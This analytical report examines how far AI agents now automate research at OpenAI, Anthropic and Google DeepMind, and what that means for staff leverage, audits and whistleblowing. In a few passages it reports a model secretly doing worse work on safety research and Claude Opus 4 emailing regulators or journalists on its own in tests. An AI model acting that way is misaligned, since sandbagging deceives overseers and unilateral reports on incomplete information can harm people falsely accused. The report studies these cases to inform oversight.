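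Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to measure directly how well a lab's staff understand its research. Independent experts embedded in the lab would choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting like a thesis defence, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, the staff would have to explain the design, code, decisions and results without using AI to produce answers. They would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

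The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the lab would have to pause the release and internal use of every system that depends on the work until someone could show that they understood it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The lab could not punish individuals for failing, since the aim is to test the organisation.

A lab would not need many audits to discover a widespread problem. If a fraction p of its projects would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding one, the lab needs 17 audits if a quarter of its projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

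The audits would help whistleblowing because staff who have to explain their agents' work can also recognise when something is wrong with it, and because the auditors would themselves be informed outsiders. The audits might also restore some of the leverage staff have when they resign. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert leaves, those who continue the work should get about two months to show that they understand it. If a whole team left and only agents knew how its system worked, the lab might have to stop building on that system.

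No lab has tried such audits yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes tests of what staff understand. Evaluators who depend on a lab's invitation are also limited in what they can disclose. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but the redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors, which is a reasonable concern, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

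### Could AI workers object instead?

If AI systems do the research, they could in principle also object to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. Such refusals could be stronger than a human boycott, because if a lab trained its model to refuse a certain kind of work, every copy would refuse it and none would give in to financial pressure.

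If one copy of a model can be talked into a task, the other copies probably can too, so thousands of copies do not provide thousands of independent chances that someone will speak up. The lab also decides how to train the model, so an executive who planned something the standard version would refuse could order a version without the refusal. The check would still depend on whether the people who train models noticed and objected.

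AI refusals are a useful check only if people can see them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A human engineer who quietly works badly doesn't warn anybody either, but a manager can at least ask the engineer about it privately.

Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders is riskier than refusing to take part in it. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when it had instructions to act boldly and found evidence of serious fraud in an invented company. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information. If a lab's agents completed a million tasks a week and wrongly reported a crime in only one of every 100,000, they would make ten false accusations a week, and investigators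 would soon stop reading their reports.

A safer arrangement would let agents send concerns to designated people inside the lab and to an outside auditor, who could check the evidence before acting. Whistleblower statutes do not cover AI systems, so they would not stop a lab from retraining an agent that complained too often. The auditor would therefore need to see complaints before managers could filter them, and to learn of any change in training that made the agents stop complaining.

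## What OpenAI has measured about automating its own research

In 2026 OpenAI published two reports on how much of its research AI agents do. The September report covers OpenAI's research organisation from January to mid-August, and the November report extends several of the same measures to October. The most useful result for assessing talent-based levers is a survey in which staff estimated how many of their colleagues the agents were worth.

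OpenAI sells Codex, the coding agent its researchers use, so it gains from showing that Codex does a lot of work. But its reports also include results unfavorable to Codex. And on the weekend the September report appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

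In the September report, OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher in these figures may therefore not design experiments, let alone be one of the few who can run the largest training jobs.

### Running time and spending

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of the November report. That is about 46 hours of running time, equivalent to nearly two agents running day and night. More than two-thirds of researchers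 had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents running at once.

Spending rose even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI calculates these figures from its list prices, which outside developers would pay, so its own cost is probably lower. Staff also don't pay for their use, so heavy use doesn't prove that the work was worth the price.

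Running time and tokens (the small chunks of text in which models read and write) measure activity, which can grow much faster than results. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use by OpenAI staff and outside academics, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. This does not imply that research went 50 times faster. Similarly, an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full agent-workday to total running time.

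The number of experiments is a closer measure of what a lab wants. It was rising in the September report, and in August experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the agents can't account for all of the increase. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off in the November charts, even though token use had grown by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had risen steeply.

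One explanation is a compute bottleneck, where computing power rather than labour limits the pace of research. OpenAI warns that computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Researchers may also have been running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would not show. If computing power is the limit, a lab that lost some of its staff might still run as many experiments as before, although it might choose them less well.

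### Which tasks the agents finish

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that a person picks and supervises, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed.

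The success rates in the November report are for much shorter tasks. When researchers gave agents tasks of two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without anyone stepping in in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These hours are estimates of how long a person would need, and an agent may take more or less time.

So in October almost two-thirds of the longer tasks either failed or needed a person's help. According to the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months to July. A walkout would remove both the people who intervene and those who do the remaining work by hand. Still, a researcher who steps in once during an agent's long task can supervise several agents, so a lab needs fewer people to supervise the tasks than it once needed to do them.

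Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models (running finished models and returning their answers). A lab short of staff could therefore hand over more of its monitoring than its serving code. Even 79% is low for work a lab wants to leave unattended overnight. If a run involved ten such tasks, and success on each were independent, an agent would complete all ten unaided only about 9% of the time (0.79¹⁰).

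The low rate on serving code suggests that the engineers who write it have kept more bargaining power than those who watch training runs. A lab earns its revenue by serving models, and its research agents also run on serving software, so a problem there would reduce revenue and slow the lab's automated research.

### How OpenAI grades its agents

For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier that goes through records of the agents' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. Nobody at OpenAI checks each task by hand. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The November percentages are also estimates.

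Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result substantially. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail, and the classifier's result is uncertain for the other 30. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. An AI grader may also miss the kinds of mistakes that an AI worker makes, especially when the work looks finished. And if the grader overestimates how long a person would need, easy tasks will be counted as hard, which makes the agents look better.

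Researchers also changed what they gave the agents, as The Rundown AI notes, so part of the improvement may come from people choosing better tasks. If agents finished 75% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones, and the models never improved, the agents would finish 23 of every 100 tasks when 20 were routine. Once researchers had learned to make 55 of them routine, the agents would finish about 46. That change alone would produce the whole rise from March to October.

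The real models did improve over those months, so the example is extreme. The September report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before. If the tasks within each time band were getting harder, the percentages understate how much the agents improved.

How much of the improvement a lab would keep after a walkout depends on its cause. The lab would still have its better models, but it would lose the departing researchers' sense of which jobs an agent can manage and how to describe them, at least until it could teach that to someone else.

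### Forty per cent of the team

OpenAI asked 101 people how much they value its agents compared with their colleagues. In The Rundown AI's paraphrase, the median respondent would in theory give up 40% of their teammates to have frontier agents for three months.

For a team of ten, this means the median respondent would be about equally happy to spend three months with six people and agents or with ten people and no agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, each of the six would have to do the work of 10/6, or about 1.7, people without agents. But the tenth person on a research team usually adds less than the second. If output instead grows with the square root of headcount, agents only need to raise the six-person team's output by a factor of √(10/6), or about 1.3, so the same answer is compatible with a large speed-up or a fairly modest one.

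The survey's respondents compared six people who have agents with ten who don't, so their answers don't imply that OpenAI could lose 40% of its researchers without slowing down. A lab hit by a walkout already has its agents, so it would go from ten people with agents to six people with agents. With or without agents, it would lose 40% of its output if output is proportional to headcount, and about 23% if output is proportional to the square root of headcount.

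The answer implies that the depleted team would still work about as fast as the full team would have without agents. The leverage of a walkout therefore depends on its goal. Staff who want a concession from managers afraid of falling behind rivals would still have leverage, because the rivals have agents too. But if the goal is to keep AI research from going faster than it did before agents, losing 40% of the staff would only cancel the speedup from agents.

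A walkout would lose force if the remaining six could take over the missing people's work by running more agents. The headcount question doesn't measure whether they could. A better question would be "If 40% of your team left tomorrow and you kept all your agents, how much less would you get done in the next three months?" Asked every few months, it would track the force of a walkout fairly directly, and it would take a lab no more effort to ask than the question OpenAI chose.

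The survey is also weak evidence about the small group of specialists whose departure would hurt a lab most. Respondents could imagine that the 40% they lose would be colleagues of average ability, or those whose work agents already do well. But a strike or mass resignation removes the people who object, and they may include someone the team can't do without.

Three months is short enough that a team can rely on experiments its absent members designed, and it won't yet miss the new staff they would have trained. The paraphrase also leaves open whether the four colleagues would return afterward. A temporary absence seems the more natural reading, and it would be a much smaller sacrifice than losing them for good.

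Another difficulty is that people in October 2026 were already working with agents all day. Someone who has arranged their work around a tool will find losing it painful, even if a team that never had it would manage fairly well. The answers probably reflect this dependence as well as the speed the agents add.

The survey recorded what people said they would choose, and no respondent actually had to let four colleagues go. People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Agents are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed. OpenAI's staff also have a stake in the company that makes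 the agents, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey.

OpenAI could get stronger evidence by letting team leaders exchange unfilled posts for a larger agent budget and publishing how many did so. Suppose a team of six gave up four unfilled posts. If the six used agents at the October median for three months, or about 63 working days, they would use roughly $900,000 of AI at list prices. Four more people would have supplied one person-year of work in that time, so at list prices the lab saves money only if a researcher costs more than about $900,000 a year. The lab's own cost of running the agents is presumably lower. Some researchers at frontier labs earn several times $900,000, but many people in a research organisation earn less.

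Despite these weaknesses, the survey is good evidence of what staff believe, and the Google dispute suggested that such beliefs can weaken employees' leverage before any AI system replaces them. If half the people in a lab would give up four in ten of their colleagues to keep their agents, an employee who threatens to resign has reason to wonder how many of the others would feel the loss. Managers who see the same survey may spend their next budget increase on computing power instead of hiring, which would leave fewer employees who could walk out later.

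### Ideas and decisions

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where the ideas behind its recent models came from. They credited people with the sample of ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. The 200 or so people on the Chinese headhunter's list specialize in pre-training, and labs pay them in large part for their good ideas about it.

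Two models are limited evidence. "Helped generate" could cover anything from an agent proposing a new method to an agent running the analysis that led a person to one. People also find it hard to say who first had an idea, particularly after working on it with an agent for weeks. The same interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", careless output that someone has to clean up. But one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last, and someone who believes that will not expect a threat to leave to be as effective in a year.

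OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced between January and August by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of the tokens were for research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the build phase. By August, every category had grown, notably monitoring runs and technical help. People still did much of the work in the build and run phases by stepping in when agents got stuck, but they did less of the routine work.

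Agents are replacing some of the technical help that OpenAI researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Questions also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and as far as OpenAI can tell, they didn't move to another channel run by people. Support engineers whom colleagues no longer need to consult have less bargaining power. They also hear less about what other teams are building, so they have less to report if something is wrong.

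High-level planning, which falls in the decide phase, remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because a decision takes very few words. An agent could write 10,000 lines of code for a project and then recommend cancelling it in one sentence, which would barely change the token count. OpenAI's statement that people still make the main decisions about its research is better evidence. But a researcher who only approves what an agent recommends would still count as deciding, and a lab could replace that researcher much more easily than one who can tell when the recommendation is wrong.

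## How much AI has sped up Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's figures measure how much work its agents do, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A month earlier Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up. The difference matters for talent-based levers because a lab that AI has greatly sped up could lose many researchers and still move as fast as it did a few years ago.

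### Eight times as much code

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

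Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint, which Anthropic described as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. By this law, speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than the step used to take. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and agents make it instantaneous, the researcher works at most twice as fast.

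Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's researchers have probably gained more than that. Kwa treats research output as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and running experiments:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

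The result hardly changes if code and other work are closer complements or closer substitutes than this formula assumes. If they are fairly strong complements, researchers soon have more code than they can use, so they spend little time writing it and put the time they save into other work. Producing eight times as much code then requires them to code about 23 times faster. If code and other work are good substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and coding about five times faster is enough. The overall gain is between 2.75 and 2.9 in both cases. Amdahl's law describes the extreme case, in which extra code is useless without more of everything else. Researchers would then have had no use for more than twice as much code, but they merged eight times as much.

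This reasoning makes two doubtful assumptions, that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Claude pads its code to the same degree, the speed-up falls to about two. Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, have used them for extras such as a diagram of a project's tasks, and Anthropic's staff may do the same. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers now write far fewer comments per line, which makes bloat more likely because unread code doesn't get trimmed. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

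### The share of research that Claude leads

Lines of code are a poor measure of who directs the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index that rates how much of its research and development AI does, based on about 15,000 sampled tasks. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work was fully autonomous.

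Claude did much of the rating, so the index depends partly on how generously Claude rates its own work. If Claude really led 18% of tasks in August and the rater wrongly counted a tenth of the others as led by Claude, the index would read about 26%. But the same error rate would have produced a figure of around 10% in February, when the index was below 1%, so a constant error rate can't explain the rise. Some of the August figure could still be error, because raters mostly confuse neighbouring levels, and more tasks came close to the line between collaborating and leading as Claude improved.

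Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

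The 64% score doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and a choice known to be bad is much easier to beat than a typical one. The improvement over five months is more informative than the score itself, but it also depends on one model's assessment of another.

Claude does better when somebody else has set the goal. In one project, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

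### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain in labour would benefit Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought such a gain very unlikely. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly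 framed, and people are poor at such estimates.

METR had evidence for the last point from its 2025 trial, in which programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. According to its description on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They brought 246 real issues, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the developers were probably wrong even about the direction of the effect. Kwa suggests that one reason people might overuse AI is that coding with it is often more fun.

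The 2025 result does not show how useful agents are now. METR (2026) ran a follow-up with newer tools and found some evidence of a speed-up in the raw data. But some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. And developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took. METR believes the true gain was larger than the raw data suggest, but considers the data only very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable for current tools.

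The developers' refusal to work without agents is evidence that agents help, since people seldom turn down paid work to keep a tool that wastes their time. But it leaves researchers without a good experiment just when it matters most to know how much agents help, because few people will now agree to be in the comparison group.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

METR based its assessment of Anthropic more on how fast the models improved than on people's impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

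The main measurement comes from an index of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and strong models soon get nearly everything right on older ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks to compare models over several years. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so two models can be scored on the same scale without having taken all the same tests.

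Anthropic keeps its own version of this index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

To turn the index into a speed-up, an analyst plots the best models' scores against time, fits one line to the earlier period and another to the recent one, and divides the new slope by the old. If the best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing in isolation, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This holds only if a point is equally hard to gain anywhere on the scale. If points at the top are easier to gain, the ratio exaggerates the speed-up.

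METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the trend jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out that reading, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

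The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide to real progress. The published data don't show which is right, so the 1.4 figure belongs in any summary of the result.

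### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the public index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's doubling comes on top of a rate that was already high.

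A lab can also progress faster by buying more chips. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have brought Anthropic to roughly 1.7 times its earlier pace. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the all-developer figure.

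Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

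Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

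Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

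Anthropic has incentives to report both higher and lower figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that the June figures came days after the company filed to go public, when impressive productivity was good for its valuation. But Anthropic would take on new obligations if it admitted to crossing its own safety threshold, which gives it a reason to report a number just under two.

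### What a doubling implies about researchers

To double a lab's pace of progress, AI must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two, because researchers are only one input to progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the lab's algorithms use that power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in capability. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate and total growth doubles, the contribution from algorithms must triple. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

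Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If output grows with the square root of each, finding improvements two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when a lab works faster, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates the required increase in labour at roughly tenfold, with great uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

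Kwa cites a simpler formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which overall speed equals labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling the speed requires only 3.5 times as much labour. The gap between 3.5 and ten arises mostly because Cotra separates the computing power used to train models from that used for experiments, while Greenblatt's formula has a single term for computing power.

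As a rough cross-check, Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's estimate from lines of code, a gain of 2.5 per researcher, into an overall speed-up of about 1.65. METR's estimate from benchmark scores gives 1.7 once the part not due to AI is removed. The two estimates use different data, so their agreement is some evidence that they are about right, although Kwa's figure is for an earlier quarter and covers only coding agents. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

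### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported seeing no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

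DeepMind and METR both used the slope of a capability index as evidence, but found different slopes. AI may have helped DeepMind less, if its agents were weaker or its staff used them less. A modest gain would also be hard to detect. If AI made DeepMind's researchers 30% faster, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress would speed up by only about 15%. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and with an index that noisy, a 15% change could easily go undetected, though a doubling would be much less likely to.

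The report's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon is harder to assess. A single model could score above the trend because of extra chips, a reorganisation or help from AI, and a benchmark index can't show which.

On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was leading the lab after Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, using the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors rather than AI systems improving one another without people. The October report and the interview may both be accurate, because AI could have done a large share of the work behind the newest models without changing the slope of an index that mostly covers older ones. However, Kavukcuoglu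 gave no number, and the head of a lab has reason to be enthusiastic when explaining faster releases. The October figures are better evidence of what had happened by October, but the interview suggests that DeepMind may report something different next time.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's measurements of Anthropic cover well-specified tasks, for which a lab can define success in advance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from 20 November, covers a wider range of tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a person. On METR's earlier tests, time horizons had been doubling about every four months. By the spring of 2026, the best models could complete tasks nearly as long as the longest in the set, so METR has now added tasks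 that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

AI progress on checkable work continued at an exponential pace, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

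A likely reason is the way labs train AI models. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer and reward the model at once. A choice of research direction can't be checked so quickly, since it may take a year to prove right or wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

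Benchmark tests can also overstate how well AI writes ordinary code. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. Later models are better, but this gap shows why a fast-rising benchmark index does not necessarily mean equally fast progress on everything a lab does.

### How many researchers a lab needs

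The three labs agree more than their headline numbers suggest. AI writes most of the production code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people still choose most of the directions at all three labs. Anthropic's 26% and DeepMind's 88% are also compatible, because a person still supervises and approves the result when Claude leads a task. Many of those tasks would therefore fall within DeepMind's 88% of changes that a human steered or contributed to.

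The estimates above differ on how much labour AI adds. If a lab's labour is its headcount multiplied by how fast each person works, a lab whose researchers work ten times faster with AI needs a tenth of its staff to match its progress without AI, given the same computing power. The table applies this calculation to those estimates.

| Estimate | Speed-up per researcher | Share of staff that would match the pace without AI |
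|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's October report, taken at face value | 1 | 100% |
| Kwa, if Claude pads its code | 2 | 50% |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 40% |
| Greenblatt's formula, if AI has doubled progress | 3.5 | 29% |
| Cotra, if AI has doubled progress | 10 | 10% |

By DeepMind's figures, losing any researchers would slow the lab below its pre-AI pace, while by Cotra's, Anthropic could lose nine in ten before slowing that much. A campaign to return AI research to its former speed would therefore need to recruit a much larger share of researchers at Anthropic than at DeepMind, even if staff at both were equally willing to join.

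The shares assume that people are interchangeable and that ten of them do ten times as much as one. Cotra stresses that ten people do less than that, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. One person working ten times faster doesn't have to wait for colleagues or explain things to them. Cutting staff would therefore reduce output less than the table implies, as long as the right people stayed.

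How much a departure would hurt a lab depends on what agents cannot yet do. Agents can most easily cover for an engineer who writes well-specified code, while losing someone who decides which experiments are worth running would set the lab back much more. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that a model had designed, so a lab that lost its evaluation designers could not yet hand their work to agents, however large its average speed-up.

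## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

Most published forecasts now put the automation of AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s. They differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Engineers lose bargaining power once AI can write all of a lab's code, but researchers who choose good experiments keep theirs until AI can do that too. Even then, the people who supervise a lab's agents keep some bargaining power as long as the agents need supervision.

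### What counts as automated

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

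Both definitions compare two extremes that no company has to choose between. A lab could pass the first milestone and keep every engineer, because engineers and agents together may do more than agents alone. OpenAI's survey question took the same form. The median respondent would give up 40% of teammates, while an automated coder has to be worth all of a company's engineers. But the alternative in the survey was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI at all (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*). Staff would presumably give up more than 40% to avoid losing AI altogether.

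OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, so it is a less demanding target than a lab that runs without people. OpenAI adds that having useful automated research would not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. A company's goal is also a plan, and the company can meet it partly by choosing a convenient definition.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of advances take months or less, goes further still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) decline to date one in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but they think governments should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their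 one dated forecast extends METR's time horizons, which they say have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take a person several months.

### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple version of their forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

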